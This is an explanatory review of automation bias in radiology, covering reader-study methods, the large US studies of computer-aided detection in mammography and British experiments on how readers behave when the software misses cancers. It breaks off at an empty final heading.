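# Automation bias in radiology and the testing of clinical AI with the clinicians who use it

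## Automation bias and how reading with AI is measured

Radiologists are doctors who diagnose disease from images of the body, such as X-rays, CT and MRI scans and ultrasound. Much of their work is searching images and judging what they find. For example, a radiologist with a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) searches it for anything suspicious, decides whether it could be cancer, and either clears the woman or recalls her for further tests. In some screening programmes trained radiographers and breast clinicians also do this job, so researchers use the term "readers" for everyone who does it. Since the 1990s more and more readers have worked with software that analyses the same image and gives its own result.

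Many of these programs score well alone, but readers who use them don't always do better and can even do worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients in which software flagged possible growths during the procedure. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with the software and in 40.4% without it. The review also describes a trial in which doctors worked through written cases, some with access to the older language model GPT-4 and some without. The model alone scored 92%, while doctors who could consult it scored 76% and doctors who could not scored 74%. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two groups of doctors.

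How software affects a reader's judgment depends partly on what it shows. Older programs, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), place marks called prompts on regions that might be abnormal, and the reader decides what each region is. Newer programs may attach a score for the likelihood of disease, suggest a diagnostic category, or write out a finding. A prompt mainly affects where the reader looks, whereas a category such as "benign" is already a diagnosis, which the reader can accept or reject.

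When the reader sees the software's marks also matters. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance for makers of detection software, distinguishes second reading from concurrent reading. In second reading, the reader completes an ordinary interpretation before seeing the marks. In concurrent reading, the marks are available from the start, so the reader may never form an opinion without them.

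### From the cockpit to the clinic

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, including one's own judgement. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues introduced the term when they studied pilots in a simulated flight, according to Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on work that grew out of the same collaboration, divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission and errors of commission. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. They make an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite contradictory information.

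In Skitka's first experiment, 80 students used a flight simulation. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. They also pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told this half that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

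The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges and map in front of them contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They still did better overall, with an average of 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for the unaided students, because they gained about eleven on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about six on the other twelve. They underestimated how often the aid announced events, guessing about 81% on average when the true figure was 94%.

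Skitka ran a similar task with 144 students and found no significant difference between crews of two and students working alone in either kind of error.

Both kinds of error also occur in radiology. A reader who misses a tumour because the software left it unmarked commits an error of omission, and one who recalls a healthy woman because of a false mark commits an error of commission. A reader who clears a woman with cancer because the software wrongly labelled the lump benign also commits an error of commission, so errors of this kind can cause missed cancers too.

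Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, systematically reviewed the evidence across fields, narrowing 13,821 papers to 74 studies. Thirty of the studies were in healthcare, including 14 on CAD, and 26 were in aviation. The CAD results were mixed. In four studies, inaccurate software made readers worse both at catching disease and at clearing healthy patients. In four others, readers with CAD caught more disease but raised more false alarms. Some found no automation bias even though their designs gave it ample opportunity to appear.

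Goddard could pool only four studies, and none came from radiology. In three, people read electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity. In the fourth, nurses checked drug infusions against computer-generated orders. Erroneous computer output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). People made 231 wrong decisions out of 427 with the erroneous output and 172 out of 407 without it. The harm was fairly consistent across the four studies. But people who never saw the computer's output still got 42% of these decisions wrong, so most of the errors in the aided groups might have happened anyway.

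### Complacency, good reasons and distrust

Researchers often explain automation bias as complacency, meaning that people stop examining the evidence carefully because a machine is also checking it. Alberdi and colleagues think this explanation is too simple. They argue that researchers have not agreed on what complacency is or how to measure it, and that the word blames the operator when the fault may lie in the tool. A busy operator may know that an aid is unreliable and still rely on it to save attention for other tasks. In their own experiments with British mammogram readers, they found harmful effects of CAD even among readers who said they mistrusted it.

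Relying on a good tool can also be rational, and a rational reader will still miss some cancers because of it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women screened, ten have cancer, and the software marks nine of those ten along with 99 of the 990 healthy women. One of the 892 unmarked women has cancer, so an unmarked woman's chance of having it is 1 in 892, down from 1 in 100 before the software ran. A reader with limited time therefore has good reason to search unmarked images less closely than marked ones. If the reader then misses the one unmarked cancer, that is an error of omission, but it results from a sensible use of time and not from preferring the software's output to contrary evidence.

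Alberdi and colleagues also describe a less obvious route. A screening service can follow up only so many women, so readers who recall more women because of the prompts may become stricter about the unprompted ones, perhaps without noticing. They may then clear a borderline case that they would have recalled without the prompts. They may still catch more cancers in total.

Distrust pulls in the opposite direction. Human-factors researchers call it disuse when people ignore automated warnings that would have helped them. It can cost cancers too: if a correct prompt sits among a cluster of obviously false ones, a reader may dismiss the lot. The software was right about that cancer and the reader missed it, which makes over-reliance an impossible explanation. A study that reports only that readers did badly with software cannot tell these cases apart, and the remedies conflict, since a warning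 against over-reliance could make a distrustful reader worse. (Economists who ran an experiment with 227 radiologists later put too much and too little weight on the machine into one formal model.)

### Comparing aided with unaided reading

A reader who agrees with a wrong suggestion is not necessarily showing automation bias. Suppose software labels a cancer benign and two readers agree. One had recognized the cancer but deferred to the software, while the other would have called it benign anyway. Only the first shows automation bias, and telling them apart requires knowing what each would have concluded without the software.

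Goddard therefore treats the "negative consultation", in which a person changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice, as the clearest measure. In four studies of text-based decision support, this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. These errors should be weighed against the gains. In one of the studies, clinicians' correct answers rose from 29% to 50% after they used the system, while 7% of cases went from right to wrong.

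The same rule can take the form of a conditional probability, as it does in Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, a small pilot that tested AI agents and not clinicians:

commission-error rate = P(final answer wrong, given that the first answer was right and the suggestion was wrong)

Even this measure needs some care, because human readers sometimes disagree with themselves when they see a case twice. A few right answers would turn wrong on a second look even without software. Studies therefore compare whole sets of aided and unaided readings, which requires measures of accuracy.

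Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the reader flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the reader clears. Neither means much alone, because a reader who flagged every patient would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

Readers in a study may also rate each case for suspicion, say from 0 to 100. Each cut-off on that scale gives a sensitivity and a specificity, and the receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off. The area under this curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect separation. AUC can be used to compare a cautious reader with a bold one, but it is based on ratings, while patients are affected by readers' decisions. The FDA recommends also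 reporting sensitivity and specificity, calculated from each reader's explicit choice to recall the patient or not.

Most of the evidence comes from reader studies, in which several clinicians interpret the same set of past cases with and without the software. For second reading, the reader can record an opinion, see the output and then immediately record another opinion. For concurrent reading, the two conditions need separate sessions, separated by an interval called a washout so that the reader forgets the case. The FDA recommends a washout of at least four weeks.

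The test cases are rarely a representative sample of practice. In the invented screening clinic above, researchers would have to screen 100,000 women to find 100 cancers that the software missed. They therefore use an enriched test set, which contains more disease, or more software errors, than a clinic would see, so that errors of omission and commission are frequent enough to count. The FDA warns that enrichment will probably also alter readers' performance compared with practice. An enriched study can show that wrong output changes decisions, but it gives a much poorer idea of how often that will happen in practice.

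### When accurate software lowers a reader's sensitivity

A short formula connects the software's accuracy with the reader's. Let p be the share of cancers that the software catches. Then:

aided sensitivity = p × (sensitivity when the software is right) + (1 − p) × (sensitivity when it is wrong)

Here "right" and "wrong" refer only to cancers, so the software is wrong when it misses one. In an invented example, a reader working alone finds 80% of cancers. With the software, the same reader finds 92% of the cancers the software catches and 45% of those it misses.

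| Share of cancers the software catches (p) | Calculation | Aided sensitivity | Change from 80% unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 × 92% + 0.10 × 45% | 87.3% | +7.3 points |
| 74.5% | 0.745 × 92% + 0.255 × 45% | about 80% | none |
| 70% | 0.70 × 92% + 0.30 × 45% | 77.9% | −2.1 points |

Setting aided sensitivity equal to unaided sensitivity gives the break-even point, p = (80 − 45) / (92 − 45), or about 74.5%. Software that catches 76% of cancers is less sensitive than this reader but still helps slightly, because it draws attention to some cancers the reader would have overlooked.

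Software that finds more cancers than a reader does can also lower that reader's detection rate. A second hypothetical reader also finds 80% of cancers alone, but dismisses more of the software's correct marks and relies more on the absence of a mark, finding 85% of the cancers the software marks and 30% of those it misses. The break-even point rises to about 91%, so software that catches 88% of cancers lowers this reader's detection rate to 78.4%.

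Software can raise the total number of cancers detected while causing readers to miss some they would have found alone. In the first row of the table, the software catches 900 of 1,000 cancers and misses 100. If the reader alone would find 80% of each group, the software adds 108 detections among the cancers it catches and removes 35 among those it misses. The total rises by 73, but 35 patients are worse off. In practice, the cancers that software misses may well be harder for people too. If the reader alone would have found only half of those 100, the software removes only five detections. A study therefore needs unaided readings of the cases on which the software failed, not just an overall unaided score.

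The same sum works for specificity, with healthy patients in place of cancers and false marks in place of missed ones.

The parts of the formula can also depend on one another, so a higher p does not simply mean a better result. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, more accurate automation tends to increase automation bias, which leaves clinicians less able to notice when the automation fails. Suppose an upgrade raises p from 90% to 95%. If the first reader still found 45% of the cancers that the software missed, aided sensitivity would rise from 87.3% to about 89.7%. If the reader came to trust the upgraded software so much that the 45% fell to 20%, aided sensitivity would reach only 88.4%, and the few patients whose cancers the software missed would be in more danger than before.

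## Computer-aided detection in American mammography

American radiologists began using computer-aided detection (CAD) on mammograms in 1998. By 2008 they used it on 74% of the screening mammograms in Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Three large studies of how CAD affected their work in ordinary clinics appeared in 2007, 2011 and 2015, when the software was already routine or quickly becoming so.

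### Approval, payment and spread

The FDA approved the M1000 ImageChecker, made by the California company R2 Technology, on 26 June 1998, according to the agency's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record. A laser scanned each film into a computer, which searched the image for possible signs of cancer and displayed it on a monitor with markers over the suspicious areas. Under the approved procedure, known as second reading, radiologists switched on the markers only after reading the films as usual, then checked the marked areas on the original film. R2 Technology's *ImageChecker D v8.1–8.3 User Manual*, written for a later digital version, describes the device as an aid to detection, not interpretation, and warns radiologists not to depend on the marks.

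The FDA (1998) explained the software's purpose in a paper for its own staff. For every 80 cancers that screening found, radiologists missed about 20. They had overlooked the signs in half of those 20, and in the other half the signs looked benign. The agency said the software raised detection from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. If the gain came from overlooked cancers, radiologists were now catching nearly eight in ten of them. That would require the software to mark most of the overlooked cancers and radiologists to pick those marks out from all the false ones.

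R2 itself had conducted the studies behind the approval, on more than 40,000 mammograms. Much of the early evidence for CAD measured what the software could mark rather than how radiologists used the marks. For example, the FDA summary for a rival system, reposted by Innolitics, describes a test on 327 past cancers. The program marked a lesion worth acting on in 23% of the earlier mammograms that radiologists had passed as negative, on average 14 months before the diagnosis. The test did not assess whether radiologists would notice those marks and believe them. Ten radiologists read with and without the software in a separate test, but its purpose was to measure specificity.

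An early result from a working clinic looked good too. Timothy Freer studied 12,860 women at a breast centre in Plano, Texas, and reported 20% more cancers found with CAD and no harmful effect on recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can't escape CAD-enhanced mammography*. (AuntMinnie is a news site for radiologists.)

AuntMinnie's *R2 Technology installs 200th mammography CAD system* (2001) reported that R2 had installed only 200 systems by October 2001. That year, radiologists used CAD on less than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and use climbed to 74% in 2008. By 2015 Medicare was paying roughly $7 per examination and many private insurers more than $20, for a total of over $400 million a year. According to UCLA Health, Medicare stopped paying for CAD in 2018. The timing suggests that payment drove much of the spread,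 although clinics were also moving from film to digital mammography in these years, which made CAD easier to install.

### Fenton's two studies

Joshua Fenton, a physician at the University of California, Davis, led the 2007 and 2011 studies. Both used data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammography records to cancer registries. The researchers could therefore see which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year of a mammogram that a radiologist had cleared.

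The 2007 study covered 429,345 mammograms of 222,135 women at 43 facilities in Washington, New Hampshire and Colorado, from 1998 to 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during that time. Their specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. These facilities read about 31,000 mammograms with CAD, so the three-percentage-point fall in specificity means roughly 930 extra false alarms. The cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

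Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so the gain amounts to about six cancers and could easily be chance. The kind of cancer detected may also have shifted. Radiologists found more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts that may or may not spread, and fewer invasive cancers, though neither change was statistically significant. CAD programs tend to mark calcifications, the small specks by which radiologists often detect DCIS, so such a shift would be plausible.

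The 2011 study was much larger, with 684,956 women and more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 90 facilities in seven states. Of those facilities, 25 adopted CAD. NEJM Clinician reports 7,722 cancers, including 1,013 in women screened with CAD. The seven states included the original three and the years overlapped, so the study was not an independent repeat. Specificity still fell with CAD, but by much less than in the earlier study. It went from 91.9% to 91.4% at the facilities that adopted CAD and rose from 91.1% to 91.3% at those that never did, according to *JNCI*, a Health Imaging news report on the study.

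Fenton and colleagues also adjusted for differences between the women, such as age and breast density. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011) reports that the odds of finding a cancer that was present were 1.06 times as high with CAD as without it, and 0.96 times as high for invasive cancers alone. Neither figure differed significantly from 1, the value that indicates no effect. The invasive cancers found with CAD were no smaller or earlier in stage than the others.

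Fenton's own results are mixed. According to The ASCO Post, his team found in a 2013 study of women in Medicare that CAD was associated with more diagnoses of DCIS and early invasive cancer, and with more unnecessary follow-up tests.

### Lehman's study and the radiologists who read both ways

Fenton's 2007 and 2011 studies left open whether CAD would do better on digital images, because scanning a film can add noise. In 2015 the radiologist Constance Lehman and colleagues reported on digital mammograms read in the same consortium between 2003 and 2009. The 271 radiologists had read 495,818 with CAD and 129,807 without. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. None of these differences was significant after adjustment, and leaving out each radiologist's first year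 with CAD did not change the results. CAD no longer seemed to cause extra false alarms, perhaps because radiologists had learned to dismiss its marks, but it did not help them find cancer either.

Differences in accuracy with and without CAD may partly reflect which radiologists had it, so Lehman and colleagues looked separately at the 107 who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without. These radiologists caught 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97), meaning the odds that a radiologist would catch a given cancer were about half as high with CAD as without. Starting from 89.6%, the interval includes both almost no fall and a steep fall to roughly 71%.

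This is the most worrying result in the three studies because each radiologist serves as their own comparison, but it rests on few cancers. The 107 radiologists read 337,572 mammograms with CAD and only 45,990 without, and the median radiologist used CAD for 93% of readings. If the cancer rate in those 45,990 matched the rate among all the mammograms read without CAD, they would include about 225 cancers, or two per radiologist, and the radiologists would have missed about 24. If they had missed cancers at the same rate as they did with CAD, they would have missed about 38. The finding therefore depends on a difference of about 14 cancers across 107 radiologists.

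The readings without CAD may also have differed for reasons unrelated to the software. Some of these radiologists worked at one site with CAD and another without, so they may have seen different patients at a different pace. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists may also have chosen CAD for the harder mammograms. They adjusted this comparison for the woman's age, race or ethnicity, and time since her last mammogram, but not for the clinic, the year or breast density. Dense tissue can hide a tumour, and across the whole study density was missing for 40% of the mammograms read without CAD, against 14% of those read with it.

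One such difference was the time since the last mammogram. Women whose mammograms were read with CAD were more likely to have had one the year before (73% against 58%), and radiologists catch a smaller share of cancers in women screened that often. Among women screened a year earlier, sensitivity was nearly the same with CAD (83.2%) as without (84.0%). The researchers had recorded this difference, so they could adjust for it.

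Lehman and colleagues advised caution about the result because it came from a subgroup. The result justifies testing whether CAD makes radiologists miss cancers, but is too weak to establish that CAD does so.

### Weak software or changed readers

CAD may have failed because the software added too little or because radiologists read differently when they had it. One argument for the first explanation is the number of false marks. Lehman and colleagues calculated that, even on the most optimistic estimate, CAD would reveal one otherwise missed cancer per 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

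Weak software cannot by itself reduce a radiologist's sensitivity below its unaided level. A radiologist who follows the instructions forms an opinion first and then only adds to it, so useless marks would not change the number of cancers found. Sensitivity falls only if the radiologist behaves differently, such as by searching less carefully because the marks are coming, or by dropping a suspicion because no mark appears. Fenton thought radiologists might be dropping suspicions in this way, and his co-author Carl D'Orsi, a radiologist, had heard of colleagues who let CAD do the first reading, as Diagnostic Imaging (2007) reported.

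Unchanged sensitivity is harder to interpret. Perhaps the software mostly marked cancers that radiologists had already seen, or perhaps it helped them find some cancers and led them to miss about as many others. The three studies cannot distinguish between these explanations, because none recorded which cancers the software had marked or what the radiologist thought before seeing the marks. In their 2007 study, Fenton and colleagues knew only whether a facility had CAD, not whether a radiologist had used it on a particular mammogram.

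A reader study by Taplin and colleagues in 2006 did separate marked from unmarked cancers. Among cancers diagnosed within a year, according to Patient Care, radiologists caught 82.7% of the marked ones without CAD and 83.1% with it. They caught 37.4% of the unmarked ones without CAD and only 30.1% with it. Both explanations therefore get some support. Correct marks added almost nothing, while missing marks seem to have cost radiologists some cancers they would otherwise have found. The unmarked cancers were also much harder to begin with, so most of the misses among them were not the software's doing. (British researchers designed experiments around such cancers.)

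Other evidence suggests that radiologists relied on CAD too little. Stamatia Destounis, a radiologist in Rochester, New York, told CancerNetwork that her colleagues did not always act on correct marks and would have found another 16% of the cancers earlier if they had. A 2014 reader study of digital mammograms by Cole and colleagues found that the marks had no overall influence on radiologists.

### The defence of CAD

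Many radiologists rejected the 2007 study when it appeared, saying that the software was old and its users were still learning. According to Ridley (2007), in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*, Fenton replied that the facilities had used CAD for 18 months on average, that excluding the first three months made no real difference, and that the effects did not fade over time. Lehman's later results with digital images also count against these objections.

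The two sides disagreed more deeply about DCIS. Stephen Feig, a radiologist at the University of California, Irvine, argued that most DCIS becomes invasive, so screening should find more of it. Fenton answered that many of these growths may develop too slowly ever to harm the woman. If Feig is right, CAD's tendency to find DCIS was a benefit that the 2007 study undervalued. These data cannot settle the question, because the researchers did not follow women long enough to see whether finding DCIS had prevented invasive cancers.

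D'Orsi, who had a financial stake in R2, blamed misuse. He said radiologists should complete their own reading first and never drop a suspicion because CAD had failed to mark it. That may well be good advice, but Fenton's point was that earlier studies might have shown CAD at its best, when used as directed, while his own showed what happened in ordinary clinics.

The physicist Robert Nishikawa argued that comparing the number of cancers found before and after a clinic adopts CAD cannot show the benefit of CAD, according to AuntMinnie's *Flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011). In his example, 100 new cancers appear each year, radiologists miss 20 of them without CAD and 10 with it, and they find every missed cancer the following year.

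| Year | New cancers | Left over from the year before | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before CAD | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| First year with CAD | 100 | 20 | 110 | 10 |
| Every later year | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

Computer-aided detection (CAD) halves the number of cancers radiologists miss, but after the first year they still find 100 cancers a year, as they did before CAD. Ten women a year benefit by learning of their cancer a year sooner.

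The argument is sound, and it applies to more than the detection rate. Lehman and colleagues stopped following a woman at her next screening mammogram, so a cancer that a radiologist missed one year and found at the next screen would not have counted as a miss. Their sensitivity figures could therefore also fail to reflect the benefit of earlier detection. Nishikawa proposed looking at the size and stage of tumours, since cancers detected earlier should be smaller and less advanced. But Fenton's 2011 study found no such shift. The argument also does not account for the extra false alarms.

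Nishikawa preferred second-reading studies, which compare a radiologist's opinions of the same mammogram before and after the CAD marks appear. In seven large studies of this kind, CAD raised the number of cancers found by 9.3% and the number of recalls by 12.4%. He admitted that radiologists who know the marks are coming may give the mammogram only a cursory first look, so CAD would get credit for cancers they would have found themselves with proper care. This design can show that the marks help radiologists find more cancers, but not whether having CAD makes the first reading worse.

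A randomized trial could have avoided many of these problems. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes the large trial that researchers ran, which assigned 31,057 women, but it compared one reader using CAD with two readers. It had no group with a single unaided reader, the usual American arrangement.

### Elmore and Lee's warning about AI

Despite the evidence against CAD, more than 92% of American imaging facilities still used it for mammography in 2016, according to UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI's benefit*. Joann Elmore, a physician who had worked on the 2007 study, and the radiologist Christoph Lee feared that newer software would follow the same path. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (2022), they warned that AI was again gaining approval through reader studies and coming into use before anyone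 knew whether it helped patients.

Lee mainly objects to the enriched test sets in those studies. A set of 240 cases might include 100 cancers, whereas a clinic would see about five in 1,000 women, and radiologists who know a set is enriched look harder and suspect cancer more often. Elmore and Carney's *Computer-aided detection of breast cancer* had pointed to the same gap between test sets and clinics years earlier, after a disappointing study of CAD in practice.

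Elmore and Lee wanted insurers to pay for AI provisionally while its makers gather evidence, and to continue only if patients do better. For mammography, that would mean finding more of the dangerous invasive cancers and having fewer interval cancers, which women discover between screens. They also wanted research on when radiologists should see the software's output. According to AuntMinnie's *What lessons can be learned from mammography CAD?*, Elmore and Lee wrote that automation bias probably harms radiologists' judgment if they see the output before making their own assessment.

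The history of CAD supports their point about approval and payment better than their point about automation bias, since the three large studies could not show why CAD failed. Newer software may also be accurate enough to succeed where ImageChecker did not. But the question about bias is more pressing now because the order of reading has changed. In a comment on the cardiologist Eric Topol's newsletter, Elmore notes that radiologists now usually see the AI's report before they look at the mammogram, while R2 told them to switch on its marks only after they had read the mammogram themselves.

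## British experiments on cancers the computer missed

British researchers recorded which cancers CAD had marked, which the three large American studies had not done. In 2001 they began a publicly funded trial of CAD for breast screening in the National Health Service (NHS). Engineers and psychologists at City University in London then reanalysed the trial's data and ran two experiments of their own to find out how readers behave when the software is wrong.

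### The NHS trial

In *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity of screening* (2005), Taylor, Champness and colleagues tested R2's ImageChecker with 50 readers from five English screening centres: 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians. Two people usually read each mammogram in British screening, and one aim was to learn whether a less qualified reader using CAD could replace a radiologist as the second reader.

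Each reader judged 180 past cases twice, once with CAD and once without, in random order. Sixty of the women had cancer. Screening had caught 40 of these cancers and missed the other 20, which appeared later as interval cancers. Readers examined the films on a light box and, in the CAD sessions, also had a paper printout of the software's marks. The researchers told them to look at the films first. The gap between the two readings could be as short as a week, while the FDA recommends four weeks, so readers may have remembered some cases. That would tend to make the two readings more alike.

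CAD made almost no difference on average. Readers missed 24.7% of cancers without it and 24.2% with it, and wrongly recalled 18.3% of healthy women without it and 18.2% with it (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005, *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*). Taylor and colleagues ran a second experiment with 35 readers on cases chosen to favour CAD. Each of the 44 cancers had previously been missed by a reader, and the researchers preferred cancers that the software had marked. Sensitivity rose from 78% to 81%, but the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 6.4. The researchers concluded that they had not made the case for using CAD in the NHS programme.

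Readers in the main trial missed a cancer in 741 of 2,994 decisions made without CAD, and the software had correctly marked the cancer in 314 of those 741. With CAD, their sensitivity rose by about half a point. It would have risen by 10.5 points if they had recalled every correctly marked cancer and still detected all the cancers they had found on their own.

### When the machine fails, how often does the reader?

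The City University group came from reliability engineering, where people study how the failure of one component affects a whole system. They treated the reader and the software as two parts of one system, each able to catch some of the other's mistakes. As in the formula for aided sensitivity, the overall score depends partly on how often the reader fails when the software has failed too.Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, added that the answer depends on the kind of cancer. They illustrated the point with invented but realistic numbers:

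| Kind of cancer | Share of all cancers | Software misses | Reader misses when software finds it | Reader misses when software misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

This reader misses 18.9% of cancers overall. If designers cut the software's misses on easy cancers to a tenth, the reader still misses 18.7%, because the reader finds most easy cancers with or without the software's help. The same improvement on difficult cancers, which are only a tenth of all cancers, lowers the reader's overall miss rate to 17.1%. Software is therefore most useful if it finds the cancers that people overlook.

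The cancers that the CAD system ImageChecker failed to mark correctly also tended to be harder for human readers. Without seeing its marks, readers in the trial missed 57.1% of these cancers, compared with 14.0% of those it had marked correctly.

### The two experiments

The trial included only about 15 cancers that CAD had missed, and only a few of those had no mark. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, therefore put together a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. CAD had marked ten of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong areas on 11, and left nine unmarked. It had missed 20 of the 30, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as 50%.

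In Study 1, 20 readers from the trial read these cases once, with CAD. The researchers wanted to estimate how often readers fail when the software fails, so they did not plan a comparison group. But sensitivity was only 52%, compared with 76% with CAD in the trial, and two of the cancers were not recalled by any reader. To find out whether the software had misled the readers or the cancers were unusually hard to see, the researchers ran Study 2, in which 19 other readers read the same cases without CAD.

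| Cancers | Number | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All | 30 | 52% | 68% |

The differences were statistically significant for the unmarked cancers and for those marked in the wrong place, but not for the correctly marked ones.

The cancers were also hard to detect. Six senior readers from Study 2 looked at them again, knowing where each one was, and thought that hardly anyone would recall the patient for seven of them. The researchers classed six of those seven as probably invisible on a mammogram. For the other cancers, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without. Among these, it was 33% with CAD and 54% without for the five unmarked cancers, and 55% and 67% for the nine with misplaced marks. So difficulty explains many of the misses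 in Study 1, but readers without CAD still did better on the same visible cancers.

### How far CAD explains the gap

The researchers could not randomly assign readers to the two studies, because they only thought of the second after seeing the results of the first. The groups had similar experience, but Study 1 had 12 radiologists and one breast clinician, while Study 2 had six of each. The mix of professions doesn't obviously favour Study 2, but the two groups may have differed in how readily they recalled women.

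The results give some reason to suspect that the readers with CAD were more reluctant to recall anyone. They did worse even on the cancers that the software marked correctly, and they cleared slightly more of the healthy women (90% against 86%). Greater reluctance would produce both differences, though neither was statistically significant.

Odds allow a fairer comparison here than percentages, since a score of 90% has little room to rise. With CAD, the odds that a reader would recall a correctly marked cancer were 0.47 times the odds without it. For unmarked cancers, excluding the six that were probably invisible, the ratio was 0.42. By this measure, the CAD group was almost as far behind on cancers the software had marked as on those it had not. The experiments alone therefore cannot show that missing marks caused the extra misses.

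The set also contained far more software errors than readers had reason to expect. They knew from the trial that CAD was fairly sensitive, and nobody told them it would do much worse on the new cases. The researchers disguised the change by including about as many correctly marked cancers as in the earlier sets. Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

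This makes the experiment a fair test of what might happen if software deteriorated without anyone noticing, for example after a clinic changed its equipment. It is a poor guide to how many cancers readers would miss in a clinic where the software worked as usual. Readers who knew about the errors might have adjusted for them. The high proportion of cancers is less of a problem for the comparison between the two groups, because both read the same cases.

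### The same readers with and without CAD

The trial data avoid the problem of unequal groups, because each reader judged every case both ways. Alberdi and colleagues separated these decisions in 2005 by whether the software had been right:

| Cases in the trial | Reader errors without CAD | Reader errors with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 314 (14.0%) | 279 (12.4%) |
| Cancers CAD missed | 427 (57.1%) | 445 (59.4%) |
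| Healthy women, no marks | 163 (15.5%) | 102 (9.7%) |
| Healthy women, false marks | 936 (18.9%) | 987 (20.0%) |

Errors fell in both rows where the software was right and rose in both where it was wrong. Only the fall in false recalls among unmarked healthy women was significant on its own. But when a reader's decisions about a cancer with and without CAD differed, the decision with CAD was more often worse if the software had missed the cancer (89 worse, 73 better) and more often better if it had marked it (113 worse, 147 better). The p-value for the difference between missed and marked cancers was 0.027, which probably overstates the certainty because the test treated decisions by 50 readers about the same few cancers as independent. When Alberdi and colleagues treated each cancer as a single observation, the p-value was 0.045.

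The harm in the trial was also much smaller than in the two experiments. Readers in the trial missed 2.3 percentage points more of the cancers that CAD had missed, while the gap between Study 1 and Study 2 was 21 points for visible unmarked cancers and 12 points for those with misplaced marks. This may be partly because most of the cancers CAD missed in the trial were on films with marks somewhere, so readers seldom saw a cancer on a mammogram with no marks.

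A reader can also recall a woman with cancer because of something other than the cancer. The City University group checked for this using the paper forms on which readers had drawn what they found suspicious. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, found that it was true of about 13.5% of recalls of women with cancer, leaving out the most obvious cancers. There were 196 such recalls with CAD and 196 without it. They may explain why readers in Study 2 made ten recalls of the two cancers that nobody in Study 1 recalled, both of which the researchers had classed as probably invisible.

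The researchers could use the forms to follow each cancerous area instead of each woman, which gave a sharper test. Readers with CAD were 1.6 points more likely to note a correctly marked area and 4.7 points less likely to note one without a correct mark. The two effects nearly cancelled out across all 82 areas. False marks had a larger effect, making readers 12.3 points more likely to note a harmless area and 4.9 points more likely to call it suspicious. Readers had clearly not been ignoring the marks. One expert decided where the cancers were, so the exact figures depend partly on that person's judgement, but the result does not depend on comparing different groups of readers.

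Two American reader studies had similar results. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues summarize one, by Zheng and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*. Seven radiologists read mammograms on which the researchers had varied the accuracy of the marks, and less accurate marks led them to miss more cancers in unmarked areas. Patient Care reported that in the other study, Taplin's, radiologists found fewer of the unmarked cancers with CAD, although their overall sensitivity barely changed (62% with CAD and 63.2% without).

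### The absence of a mark as reassurance

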